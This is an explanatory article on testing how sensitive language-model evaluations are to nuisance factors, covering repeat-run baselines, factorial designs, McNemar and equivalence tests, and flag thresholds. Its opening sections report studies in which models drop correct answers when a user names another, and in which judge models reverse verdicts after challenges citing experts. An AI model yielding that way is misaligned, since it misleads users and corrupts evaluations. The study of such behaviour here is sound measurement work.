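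The follow rate may also overstate the effect of naming an answer. Suppose a model changes its answer to a four-option question 60% of the time after any objection. If the user doesn't name an answer, the model picks one of the other three options at random, so it matches the user's favoured answer only 20% of the time. If the user names one, it could match 60% of the time, even though it is no more likely to change its answer. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because on questions that Llama-3.1-8B had first answered correctly, the share that became wrong rose from 29.3% to 59.2% when the user named an answer.

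Following the user can also correct a mistake. When the same model's first answer was wrong and the user named the right one, the model switched to it 96% of the time. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting right-to-wrong changes separately from wrong-to-right changes.

Claimed expertise had little effect by itself. In the free-text test, Llama-3.1-8B followed 58.9% of plain objections and 61.6% of objections from a user who claimed to work in the field. It followed 78.4% when the user also gave a made-up justification. SycEval's late objections start naming an answer at this third level, so an evaluator who compared only the first and third levels could mistake the effect of a named answer for deference to an expert.

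Where an unrelated instruction appears can cause a similar confusion. SycEval's objections end with a request for a concise answer, which makes replies easier to grade. When the researchers moved that sentence into the original question, Llama-3.1-8B's follow rate fell by 5.1 points and Qwen3-4B's hardly changed. In the multiple-choice test, moving a similar instruction raised the share of right answers that Qwen2.5-3B gave up by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's share by 7.8 points. The two multiple-choice instructions had slightly different wording, and the difference between the models isn't significant under the strictest correction for the study's 41 comparisons. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

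### Authority claims and judges

A judge can also change its verdict when someone cites an authority. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each compare 100 pairs of answers, then challenged the verdicts by expressing doubt, presenting an argument or saying that outside experts disagreed. The user never claimed to be an expert, so the test measures deference to experts whom the user cites.

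The judges changed 1% of their verdicts when they saw the same prompt again and none after a neutral request to reconsider. When a challenge favoured the answer they had rejected, they changed 49% of their verdicts overall and 74% after challenges that cited experts. In a second test, the researchers chose the favoured answer without regard to the judge's verdict, and the rates fell to 19.4% overall and 31.7% after challenges that cited experts.

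We would expect a fall of about half. If the favoured answer is random, about half the challenges support the judge's own verdict and give no reason to change it. A judge that changed its verdict after 49% of opposing challenges, and never after supporting ones, would change 24.5% of its verdicts overall.

But such a judge would also move towards the favoured answers, and these judges didn't. They chose the favoured answer 51.3% of the time after a neutral request and 49.4% after a challenge. If the neutral verdicts matched the original ones, as they did in the first test, the judges changed about 18% of the verdicts that the challenge opposed and 21% of those it supported. The 18% is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the first test. The judges may have reacted to being told that experts disagreed, even when the prompt favoured the answer they had already chosen, but that would explain only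 the changes after supportive challenges.

Dutta and Moharir combine the two kinds of change in an Evaluation Robustness Score:

$$\text{ERS} = 1 - (\alpha\,\text{PS} + \beta\,\text{DS})$$

PS (persuasion susceptibility) is the share of verdicts that change after a challenge. DS (directional steering) is the increase in verdicts for the favoured answer compared with a neutral request, or zero if there is no increase. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1, and the researchers set both to 0.5. A score of 1 means challenges had no effect.

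The second test gives a score of 1 − 0.5 × 0.194 = 0.903. The first gives 0.51, but every changed verdict in that test also moved towards the favoured answer, so the formula counts the same 49% twice. The score can also hide severe instability. A judge that reversed every verdict, whichever answer the challenge favoured, would have a PS of 1 and a DS of about 0 in the second test. It would score 0.5, almost the same as the real judges in the first test.

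Changing a verdict can be right if the first one was wrong. In the first test, agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48% after challenges that cited experts. Of all the changes that could be compared with human preferences, 64% moved away from them. The judges were somewhat more likely to change verdicts that disagreed with people (54%) than those that agreed (45%). But most of their original verdicts agreed with people, so even random changes would have lowered agreement overall.

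## Designing a sensitivity check

A sensitivity check reruns an evaluation with one nuisance factor changed and the task held fixed. The rerun is easy, but it is harder to make sure that any difference in the results comes from that factor. Several of the experiments described so far failed to do this. In one, the prompts with test cues also asked the model to show its work. In another, only the early objections named an answer.

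### The procedure

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether the order of the options affects a model's results on a test of 500 science questions.

1. State what must stay the same. The model should choose the same option text in both orders, whatever letter stands next to it.
2. Choose items for which that holds. An option such as "both A and B" loses its meaning when the options move, so the evaluator drops any question that has one.
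3. Change one factor. The evaluator reverses the options and updates the answer key to match.
4. Keep everything else identical, including the model version, the instructions, the solved examples, the temperature, the limit on the length of replies and the program that extracts the answers.
5. Run the original version again to find out how many results change when the test does not.
6. Pair the results by item, so that each question's result in one order sits next to its result in the other.
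7. Report the average shift and the flip rate separately.

Evaluators can easily skip the first two steps. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for auditing judges that includes both. For every change to a prompt or answer, the program specifies whether the verdict should stay the same or move in a stated direction. In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash graded 250 items from the MT-Bench chat benchmark on a scale from 1 to 10. The program's planning model left out changes in length because the scoring guide rewarded depth, so a longer answer might deserve a higher grade. It included a reordering of the scoring guide, which moved 15.9% of the grades by more than one point, compared with 4.0% when the judge graded unchanged items again. One item's average grade fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

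### The repeat-run baseline

Suppose 6% of results change when the evaluator runs the same test twice, and 9% change when the second run has the options in a new order. The new order then accounts for about 3 of those 9 percentage points.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model gets an item right in the original order, and $q$ the probability in the new order. If the baseline is the average of repeats in both orders, the expected excess on each item is $(p-q)^2$, as in the test of reworded judge prompts. The 3-point excess could come from 3% of items going from always right to always wrong, or from a third of the items becoming 30 points more or less likely to be right.

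An evaluator who repeats only the original version has to assume that the new version is equally noisy. Suppose accuracy on an item is $p$ = 0.6 in the original order and $q$ = 0.9 in the new order. Two original runs differ 48% of the time, but an original and a new run differ only 42% of the time. Subtracting the original baseline therefore gives an excess of −6 points, even though the new order raised accuracy by 30 points. If the evaluator repeats both versions, the baseline is the average of 48% and 18%, or 33%, which gives the correct excess of 9 points.

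The subtraction also assumes that the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. If the evaluator makes both original runs on Monday and the changed run a week later, the excess includes the effect of anything the provider altered in between. If the provider returns stored replies to repeated prompts, the baseline will be too low.

How a test is repeated can affect how many answers change. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, gave a 4-billion-parameter model 3,380 questions in separate prompts at temperature zero, and varied the settings of the software that runs the model. Restarting the software without changing anything flipped 1.38% of the graded answers. Sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.72%, because the software then processed different requests together.

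Seven of the settings should have had no effect on the answers. Three of them flipped reliably more answers than a restart did, but so did both reordered runs, in which no setting had changed. None of the seven flipped reliably more answers than reordering did. Like reordering, a new prompt can change which requests the software processes together, so reordered runs are a safer baseline than restarts.

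Another setting, which stored the model's intermediate results at lower precision, flipped 3.36% of the answers, 1.65 percentage points more than reordering did. Compared with one of the reference runs, it turned 63 wrong answers right and 61 right answers wrong, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed these changes.

One repeat is not enough to establish a baseline. Any two of Rane's three restarts differed on between 25 and 62 questions. When the baseline came from the pair that differed on 25, the third restart failed the check although nothing had changed. Rane recommends at least three runs. They should also use the same questions as the check, since the seven settings flipped 4.5–6.5% of answers on long mathematics problems but less than 0.5% on MMLU.

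Evaluators also can't reuse a baseline measured on another judge. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) reran four judges ten times at temperature zero and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and benchmark. The baseline also depends on how changes are counted. In a pilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each. Its verdict changed at least once on 20% of the pairs, but any two runs differed on only 6.4% on average. The 20% figure grows with the number of runs, so it is the wrong baseline for comparing one original run with one changed run.

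A second pilot shows why results need to be paired across versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 2.86% of its verdicts between identical runs when one model's answers came first, and 2.89% when the other's did. These rates don't rule out position bias, since the judges tested by Norman and colleagues were biased despite giving steady verdicts in reruns. Ayyagari nonetheless takes the similarity of the two rates as evidence against position bias for this pair of models. The same model also won overall in both orders, which rules out only a position bias strong enough to change the winner. A flip rate between the two orders would have tested for position bias directly.

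The baseline and the check must also use the same unit. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately models call software functions and reported that small edits to the request caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as reruns. However, the rerun figure appears to be the spread of whole-test scores, while the edit figure is the spread of differences on single items, which is naturally much larger. Converted to flip rates, the results for Gemini 3.5 Flash are about 1.3% for reruns and 2.7–4.4% for edits, so the edits still had an effect, but a far smaller one than the ratios suggest.

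Free-text replies may have no right-or-wrong result to flip. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) sample several replies to each version of a prompt. They measure how similar the replies to the original prompt are to each other, then compare that with how similar they are to the replies to the changed prompt. They use several replies because two single replies can differ even when the change has no effect. Even if the method finds no difference, the replies may differ in a way the similarity measure misses, such as the dose in an otherwise identical sentence about a medicine.

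### Four factors at once

Changing one factor at a time can miss interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B choose between a better and a worse answer to each of 102 tasks. They used two answer orders and two instructions, a neutral one and a strict one that asked for a tie unless one answer had a material advantage. The table shows how often the judge chose the better answer.

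| Instruction | First order | Second order | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 87.3% | 77.5% | −9.8 points |
| Strict | 46.1% | 71.6% | +25.5 points |

The interaction is 25.5 − (−9.8) = 35.3 points. An evaluator who tested the order with only the neutral instruction would have concluded that the second order made the judge slightly worse. Usami and colleagues caution that changes to the service during the experiment could have contributed to this result.

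A factorial design tests every combination of the factors, so the evaluator can detect interactions between them. Suppose the evaluator tests an early and a late place in the queue, two option orders, two wordings, and prompts with and without a user persona. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions of each item, so 500 items require 8,000 answers before any repeats.

A half fraction uses eight of the 16 versions and needs 4,000 answers. One way to choose the eight versions is to keep those with an even number of changed factors. In this table, a plus sign marks a changed factor.

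| Version | Queue position | Option order | Wording | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − |
| 2 | + | + | − | − |
| 3 | + | − | + | − |
| 4 | + | − | − | + |
| 5 | − | + | + | − |
| 6 | − | + | − | + |
| 7 | − | − | + | + |
| 8 | + | + | + | + |

To estimate the effect of queue position, the evaluator subtracts the average score of versions 1, 5, 6 and 7 from that of versions 2, 3, 4 and 8. Each of the other factors is changed in two of the four versions in each group, so its own effect cancels. Changing one factor at a time would take only five versions, but each estimate would compare just two of them. If random variation is equally large in every version, comparing averages of four versions instead halves the standard error.

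Running only eight versions makes some interactions impossible to separate. In versions 1, 2, 7 and 8, queue position and option order are either both changed or both unchanged, and so are wording and persona. If these four versions score higher than the other four, the evaluator can't tell which of the two pairs interacts. The same problem arises for position and wording versus order and persona, and for position and persona versus order and wording. The effect of each single factor is also mixed with the joint interaction of the other three, which evaluators usually assume to be small. Evaluators can separate all of these effects by running the other eight versions too.

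A half fraction also can't isolate the flip rate for a single factor, because any two of its versions differ in at least two factors. An evaluator could run the eight versions on the whole test to measure average shifts, then run all 16 on a smaller sample of items to measure flips.

Two levels are also too few to describe a queue with many slots. A Latin square rotates the items so that each one appears once in every slot. For four items, or four groups of items, this takes four queues instead of the 24 needed to cover every possible order.

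| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Queue 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Queue 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Queue 4 | D | A | C | B |

In the table, every item comes directly after every other item exactly once. Statisticians call this a Williams design. Moving every item along by one slot would also produce a Latin square, but B would come directly after A in three of the four queues. If A affected the verdict on B, the evaluator might mistake this for something about B itself. A Williams design needs as many queues as items if the number of items is even, and twice as many if it is odd, so 25 items would need 50 queues.

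Usami and colleagues checked whether the sequence of their calls to the judges had affected the verdicts. In an earlier experiment, they had sent the calls in a fixed sequence, so a gradual change in the service or an influence from the previous call could have looked like an effect of the instruction or the answer order. They repeated the experiment on the same items, using a Williams design to balance the sequence, and all 816 valid verdicts stayed the same.

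Those calls were separate, and carryover is more likely when items share a prompt. A Williams design balances only which item comes immediately before each one, but GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on research proposals also depended on the verdict three places back. Every queue also contains the same items, so the design can't show how the choice of items in a batch affects scores.

### Cases with a known result

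A check can itself be faulty, so evaluators also need cases with a known correct result. Usami and colleagues showed judges two identical copies of an answer and allowed ties. They call any preference between the copies "dark current", after the signal a light sensor produces in darkness.

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B each judged 102 such pairs under both instructions, and neither ever preferred a copy. This result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.9%. A judge that prefers a copy with probability $r$ will declare 102 ties in a row with probability $(1-r)^{102}$, which falls to 5% when $r$ is 2.9%.

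A judge that called everything a tie would also pass a test that used only identical copies. So the researchers paired the same answers with worse ones from the benchmark and counted how often the judge chose the better answer. With the strict instruction, the rate for Qwen2.5-32B fell from 82.4% to 58.8%, and its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 verdicts. Some of those ties may have been reasonable if the difference in quality was small. But an evaluator who tested only identical copies would have seen no difference between the two instructions.

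A test on identical copies can also miss a strong slot preference, so it can't replace swapping the order of real answers. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie for all 40 pairs of identical texts. But when given 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same list of requirements, it chose the same slot in both orders on 58 of them. Perhaps the model recognised exact repetition but chose by position when the texts differed.

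A sensitivity check should count blank answers separately. The same model preferred one of two empty or whitespace-only answers in all 80 calls. Pooling these with the 40 ties on ordinary text gives a false-preference rate of 67%, although the rate was 100% on blank answers and 0% on ordinary text.

Hassell and colleagues also test a judge's sensitivity by damaging an answer and checking whether the grade falls. Gemma 3 4B looked the most stable of their three judges on MT-Bench, changing 2.4–2.8% of its grades after irrelevant edits, compared with about 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But it detected only 47–53% of the damaged answers, while DeepSeek detected 65–69%. Gemma may have been stable partly because its grades depended less on the answers.

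### Saturated answers

A nuisance factor has little visible effect on an answer the model is almost certain to give, just as the order of two answers matters less when one is much better. A test made up of such items could show almost no shift, even though the same factor could decide closer cases.

Kang (2026) ran into this problem in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* when testing Qwen3-4B using a regularity from opinion surveys. In a 1997 Gallup poll, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him after Al Gore. For Gore, the figures were 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. But the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was almost the same in both orders, at 22.1% and 22.5%.

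The QQ (quantum question) equality states that these shares are equal. It comes from a model of judgment that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, and it holds approximately in 72 sets of human data. Let $P_{AB}$ be the probability of a pair of answers when question A comes first, and $P_{BA}$ the probability when B comes first. Each pair lists the answers in the order in which they were given. Then

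$$P_{AB}(\text{yes, no}) + P_{AB}(\text{no, yes}) = P_{BA}(\text{yes, no}) + P_{BA}(\text{no, yes})$$

Kang asked the model 18 pairs of questions in both orders and read the probabilities of its two permitted answers directly. Seventeen of the 18 pairs were saturated, meaning that one answer had a probability above 0.99 at more than half of the measured points. When Kang asked the model to answer as a survey respondent, seven of eight pairs were still saturated.

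Five pairs satisfied the QQ equality, but order affected them very differently. In three of them, it changed the answers very little. In the other two, it changed the share of yes answers by 19 to 39 points per question. In one of these two, the model always gave the same answer to both questions, so the share of differing answers was zero in either order, even though the answers themselves had changed. Satisfying the equality therefore doesn't rule out order effects, and a simple tendency to repeat the first answer can also satisfy it.

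Large effects were still visible despite saturation. Most saturated pairs violated the equality, some because an answer switched almost completely with the order. Swapping the answer letters also changed whether the equality held for four of 13 pairs. The study covers one small model and one way of asking, so saturation may be less common elsewhere. But all the technical checks had passed, and without the count of saturated pairs, Kang might have read the results as evidence about how the model forms its judgments.

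An evaluator who finds no effect should report how many items were saturated and repeat the check on items where the model is less certain. Without access to the model's answer probabilities, the evaluator can estimate certainty only roughly from repeated runs, because ten runs can easily miss an answer that the model gives 10% of the time.

### Failures that imitate sensitivity

A technical fault between the prompt and the score can also change a result. Usami and colleagues asked another judge, Devstral Small 2, for a bare verdict in a fixed data format, but it often wrapped the verdict in code formatting that their program rejected. This happened in 188 of 306 replies with the neutral instruction and 23 of 306 with the strict one. If the program had counted these replies as wrong verdicts, the judge would have looked extremely sensitive to the instruction. The researchers reported no accuracy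 figure for this judge.

Unreadable replies should have their own category, so the evaluator can report the score twice, once counting them as wrong and once leaving them out. In Chen and colleagues' tests of function-calling models, malformed output caused 30% of Llama 3.1 8B's failures but less than 1% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's, so the same parsing rule can affect two models very differently.

Replies that hit the length limit cause a similar problem, especially if the verdict comes last. In Ayyagari's second pilot, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were missing because its explanations ran past 4,096 tokens. Ayyagari attributes this to repetitive text caused by a very small allowance for reasoning. Requiring a structured reply with a separate field for the verdict almost eliminated the failures. A changed prompt could lower a model's score in the same way just by making it write more,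 so the evaluator should compare how many replies reach the limit under each version of the prompt.

The model behind a service can change during the check. Chen and colleagues' program stops if the provider reports a different model name, which catches an announced replacement. But a provider could also keep the name and switch to lower-precision storage like the kind Rane tested, which roughly doubled the flip rate. Alternating between the original and altered versions spreads the effect of such a switch over both, and running the original again at the end helps detect it.

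Paraphrases can make a question harder. "What is 15% of 80?" and "A shop takes 15% off an 80-euro coat. How much does the buyer save?" have the same answer, but the second also requires working out which calculation to do. A model that fails only the second has trouble with word problems, which may be part of what the test should measure.

In Hassell and colleagues' program, a separate model checks each variant and discards those that change the task, though the researchers acknowledge that it can make mistakes. Switching the model that wrote the variants changed the flip rates for irrelevant edits by only 0.5 points on average, so the results didn't depend much on one model's style. Two models could still make the same questions harder when rewriting them. As a further check, people who know the subject can answer both the original and the variant. The evaluator can also use several paraphrases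 and report the results for each one separately. If one paraphrase lowers every model's score and the others lower none, it is probably just a harder question.

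## Setting the threshold for a flag

Almost every sensitivity check finds some difference, so the evaluator needs a threshold to decide which differences to investigate. The threshold can be statistical significance, a minimum shift in points, a maximum flip rate, or a change in the ranking or decision that the score supports. A result can be flagged under one of these thresholds but not another.

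Suppose an evaluator reverses the order of the answer options in a 1,000-question test, and a model's score falls from 83.0% to 80.5%. Sixty answers go from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right, so the shift is 2.5 points and the flip rate is 9.5%.

| Threshold | Result | Flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Significant at the 5% level | p = 0.010 | Yes |
| Significant after correction for 80 tests | p = 0.010, limit 0.000625 | No |
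| Shift of at least 5 points | 2.5 points | No |
| Flip rate above 5% | 9.5% | Yes |
| Score crosses a pass mark of 80% | 83.0% and 80.5% | No |
| Score crosses a pass mark of 82% | 83.0% and 80.5% | Yes |

### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for paired right-or-wrong results is one that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the items with the same result in both versions and compares the number of flips in each direction. If $b$ items go from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right, the test statistic is

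$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

If the new order has no average effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Here it is 25²/95 = 6.58. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no average effect, is about 0.010. The 95% interval for the shift on similar questions is

$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

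which gives 0.6 to 4.4 points. An evaluator who treated the two runs as separate samples of questions would get a p-value of 0.15 and miss the shift.

The formula is an approximation and is unreliable when there are few flips. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) applies McNemar's test to prompts that vary in format, persona and urgency, using 164 coding problems. If 16 of them flipped, 12 one way and 4 the other, the formula would give p = 0.046. An exact calculation, which treats each flip as a coin toss, gives p = 0.077. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact version for fewer than 25 flips.

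The choice between an approximate and an exact significance test can matter even with a large sample. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compares two models that differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gives p = 0.049 and the exact test gives p = 0.054, so with a 0.05 threshold, an evaluator who chose the test after seeing both results could decide whether the difference counted as significant.

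McNemar's test also assumes that the questions are independent, but answers to questions on the same subject or passage often shift together. To correct for this, Kotawala multiplies the variance by the design effect, $1 + (m-1)r$, where $m$ is the average number of questions in a group and $r$ is the correlation between shifts within a group. If the 1,000 questions came in groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be 1.95. The test statistic would fall from 6.58 to about 3.4, and the shift would no longer be significant.

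The correction can be much larger. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala compared two models that were 6.6 points apart and adjacent in a top-ten ranking. Detecting such a gap reliably would take about 430 questions if they were independent. Grouping the questions into their 14 subjects raised the required number to 13,621, more than the 12,032 in the benchmark.

### When no shift appears

A nonsignificant result does not show that a score is stable, because the test may have been too small to detect a shift. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that any shift is small. The evaluator declares a margin, the largest acceptable shift, and then tests whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. They do if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the margin. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

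The table shows the same 2.5-point shift and 9.5% flip rate in tests of different sizes, with a margin of 5 points.

| Items | Flips in each direction | p-value | 90% interval for the shift | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 and 7 | 0.36 (exact) | −1.1 to 6.1 | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 60 and 35 | 0.010 | 0.9 to 4.1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 600 and 350 | below 0.001 | 2.0 to 3.0 | Yes |

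With 200 items, the shift isn't significant, but it could still be larger than 5 points. With 1,000, the evaluator can conclude that the order has an effect, but one smaller than 5 points.

The number of items needed depends on the flip rate. If the true shift is zero and a share $f$ of the items flips, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of showing equivalence within a margin $m$ needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 f}{m^2}$$

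At a flip rate of 9.5%, a margin of 5 points requires about 330 items, and a margin of 2 points requires about 2,000. If the true shift is not zero, more items are needed.

In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates how many test items are needed to show that a compressed model scores within a given margin of the original. For a margin of 2 points, the results are 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for GPQA. GPQA is harder but needs fewer items because compression typically flipped only 4.8% of its results between right and wrong, compared with 14.0% on MMLU. However, Singh's formula uses 0.842 where it should use 1.282, so these numbers give only about a 60% chance of showing equivalence. The intended 80% chance would require about 3,000 items for MMLU and 1,040 for GPQA.

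Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance. A developer who says a score is "robust to option order" without giving a margin makes the same kind of claim, and readers can't test it.

### Limits on points and flips

A fixed limit in points is easy to understand, but it doesn't account for chance. With a flip rate of 9.5% and no real effect, a test of only 100 items would show a shift of at least 5 points roughly one time in seven. On a very large test, a 5-point limit could miss a real shift of 4 points.

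In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of threshold on the same runs. They tested modified versions of several models on up to 25,282 questions. The limits of 2 points and 5% come from informal remarks in Dutta and colleagues' study of compressed models. The table shows four results for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Version | Change in accuracy | Flip rate | Over 2 points? | Flip rate at least 5%? | Significant loss? |
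|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | +0.02 points | 1.3% | No | No | No |
| 8-bit model | +0.04 points | 8.7% | No | Yes | No |
| 8-bit attention and stored results | −0.79 points | 9.0% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4-bit weights | −1.73 points | 12.6% | No | Yes | Yes |

The 2-point limit missed two losses that chance is very unlikely to explain. Kübler and colleagues suggest that the flip limit wrongly flagged the 8-bit model, whose accuracy had not fallen. They argue that flips are not a principled basis for a test because flips also occur when nothing important has changed.

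That argument works if only the average matters. But rerunning the unmodified model, even on different hardware or software, flipped at most 2.8% of the results, compared with 8.7% for the 8-bit model. Someone relying on individual answers would have had good reason to investigate. McNemar's test can't replace a flip limit for this purpose, because its statistic would be zero if 150 items flipped in each direction.

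A flip limit should therefore apply to the excess over the repeat-run baseline. In the example, the baseline is 6%, so the excess is 3.5 percentage points. A 5% limit on the raw flip rate would have flagged the model even if the evaluator had changed nothing.

### Eighty tests at once

Suppose an evaluator checks 20 models for all four nuisance factors, which makes 80 tests. If none of the factors had any average effect, about four tests would still be significant at the 5% level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 98%.

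The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.05/80 = 0.000625. The p-value in the example is 0.010, well above this limit, so the result does not pass. With 95 flips in total, the shift would have to reach 3.5 points to pass.

Holm's method is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's but also keeps the chance of any false flag to at most 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/80, the next with 0.05/79 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false flags among all flags. It would flag the example if at least 17 of the 80 tests had p-values of 0.010 or lower.

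All of these corrections make real effects harder to find. If the true shift were 2.5 points, a test like the one in the example would detect it about 73% of the time at the 5% level, but only about 20% with the Bonferroni limit. The evaluator could instead use the 5% level to choose which models to investigate, then repeat each significant test on new questions. Two rounds of 1,000 questions each would leave an average of 0.2 false flags among the 80 tests and would detect a real 2.5-point shift about 53% of the time. Repeating the test on the same questions wouldn't work as well, because the same unlucky selection could produce a false result twice.

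The evaluator also has to decide which tests belong together. Counting only the four tests on one model gives a Bonferroni limit of 0.0125, which the example would pass. Kotawala declares the groups of tests before looking at any p-values, which prevents researchers from choosing the group that gives the answer they want.

### A change in ranking or decision

A shift changes a ranking only if it affects the models differently, so an evaluator has to run the check on every ranked model to know whether the ranking is stable.

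Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, offer a simple test for reversals in a proposition published in May 2026. They define a configuration as one complete set of choices about how to run a benchmark. Let $N_+$ be the number of configurations in which model A scores higher than model B, $N_-$ the number in which B scores higher, and $|C|$ the total. Their measure of disagreement is

$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_+, N_-)}{|C|}$$

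According to the proposition, changing the configuration can reverse the two models' ranking exactly when $\rho$ is above zero. This follows from the definition, because the smaller count is zero only if one model never leads. Suppose A leads in 30 of 48 configurations, B leads in 15, and they tie in three. Then $\rho$ is 15/48, or 31%, and two different configurations chosen at random would give opposite rankings 40% of the time. If A led in 45 and tied in three, $\rho$ would be zero, but the result would still vary between a lead for A and a tie.

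Li and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and related behaviour. On four of the benchmarks, they used 48 configurations that varied the prompt template, the number of solved examples, the sampling settings and the scoring method. On every benchmark, at least one pair of models swapped ranks. The highest value of $\rho$ was 47.9%, on TruthfulQA. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared.

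The scoring method explains part of this. Scoring TruthfulQA only by the probabilities of the listed answers gave the same order in all 12 configurations. With written answers only, the highest $\rho$ was still 36.1%. These figures also combine the effects of wording with those of choices outside the four nuisance factors, such as sampling temperature.

A threshold of $\rho > 0$ is too sensitive for a flag. It treats a lead of one question the same as a lead of 100, so chance can produce a reversal between two similar models. Adding configurations makes such a reversal more likely. A better rule would require each of the two models to lead by a declared margin in at least one configuration.

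Many decisions depend on a pass mark instead of a ranking. Li and colleagues calculated how often two configurations gave the same model different pass-or-fail results. For Qwen-2.5-7B on BBQ, a test of social bias, the rate was 25.4% with a pass mark of 50% and 49.6% with one of 70%. On ToxiGen, which tests whether models recognise implicit hate, no result changed with a pass mark of 50%, because every model passed in every configuration. With a pass mark of 80%, up to 50.3% of configuration pairs gave different results. Whether a shift in score changes a decision therefore depends heavily on how far the score is from the pass mark.

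### Thresholds that researchers use

There seems to be no standard cut-off for flagging an effect of queue position, presentation order, framing or user persona. Kübler and colleagues knew of no explicit rule for when a change in accuracy is statistically significant, and Kotawala writes that there is no standard for what to publish alongside a gap between two models. Both statements are about research practice, so a regulator or standards body could still have set a limit for a particular use.

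*Typedbench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most to a written set of rules. The benchmark tests models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Its automatic audit raises a flag if a model that sees only the case, or only the answer options, scores over 10 points more than it would by always giving the most common answer. This limit applies to shortcuts in the questions, not to order or wording, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 10.

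One of these flags had an innocent explanation. Jev, a closed model, sorted customer messages into the right queue 87% of the time without descriptions of the queues, compared with 24% for always choosing the most common queue. The queue names, such as "billing", contained enough information to sort most messages.

Sharma and colleagues test differences between models using McNemar's test with Holm's correction. Of 60 comparisons, 44 showed a difference of more than 5 points, and 43 of those remained significant after correction. They also run a canary, a fixed set of 200 items, at the start of each session with a hosted model. If the canary shows that the model has drifted since the last accepted run, they don't combine results from before and after the change. They don't state how large a difference counts as drift.

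TypedBench sets no threshold for sensitivity to wording and instead reports the range of scores. Jev's accuracy on one question about the priority of customer messages ranged from 71% to 95% across fair wordings of the question and its rule. For option order, the benchmark uses a significance test, which flags even very small preferences. Jev chose the first of six options 17.9% of the time instead of the expected 16.7%, and the test of its choices across all six slots gave a p-value below 10⁻⁸.

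Other studies give reasons for their equivalence margins. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, because this is about a fifth of the scores' standard deviation and smaller than the usual disagreement between human raters. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points, because the gap between its two groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and repeats the analysis with margins of 3 and 7. The comparison with rater disagreement transfers more easily to sensitivity checks, because a shift smaller than the disagreement between competent graders is hard to call a fault in the model. The 5-point margin seems to rely on the study's own results, so it is harder to know whether different results would have led to a different margin.

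### Fixing the threshold before the run

A small change in the margin can reverse a conclusion. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their loss, a measure of prediction error. Five pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who had seen the data could have reported either result and justified the margin afterwards. In the example of the reversed options, the result would fail with a margin of 4 points and pass with a margin of 4.2.

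Sometimes the evaluator has no good basis for setting a margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates the smallest margin that each result would have passed, but reports it only as a limit on how large the effect could be. For the reversed options, this limit is 4.1 points. Readers can compare it with the shift that matters to them, but the evaluator can't claim that the result passed a test.

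A fixed number of points is also a poor choice when the same score supports different decisions. Before the run, the evaluator can write down a rule based on the decision, such as flagging a model if the shift changes its result between pass and fail, or if the 90% interval for the shift includes a value large enough to do so. With a pass mark of 80%, the model in the example passes in both orders, but it starts only 3 points above the mark and the interval extends to 4.1 points, so the rule would flag it. With a pass mark of 75%, the model starts 8 points above the mark, and the same shift would not raise a flag.

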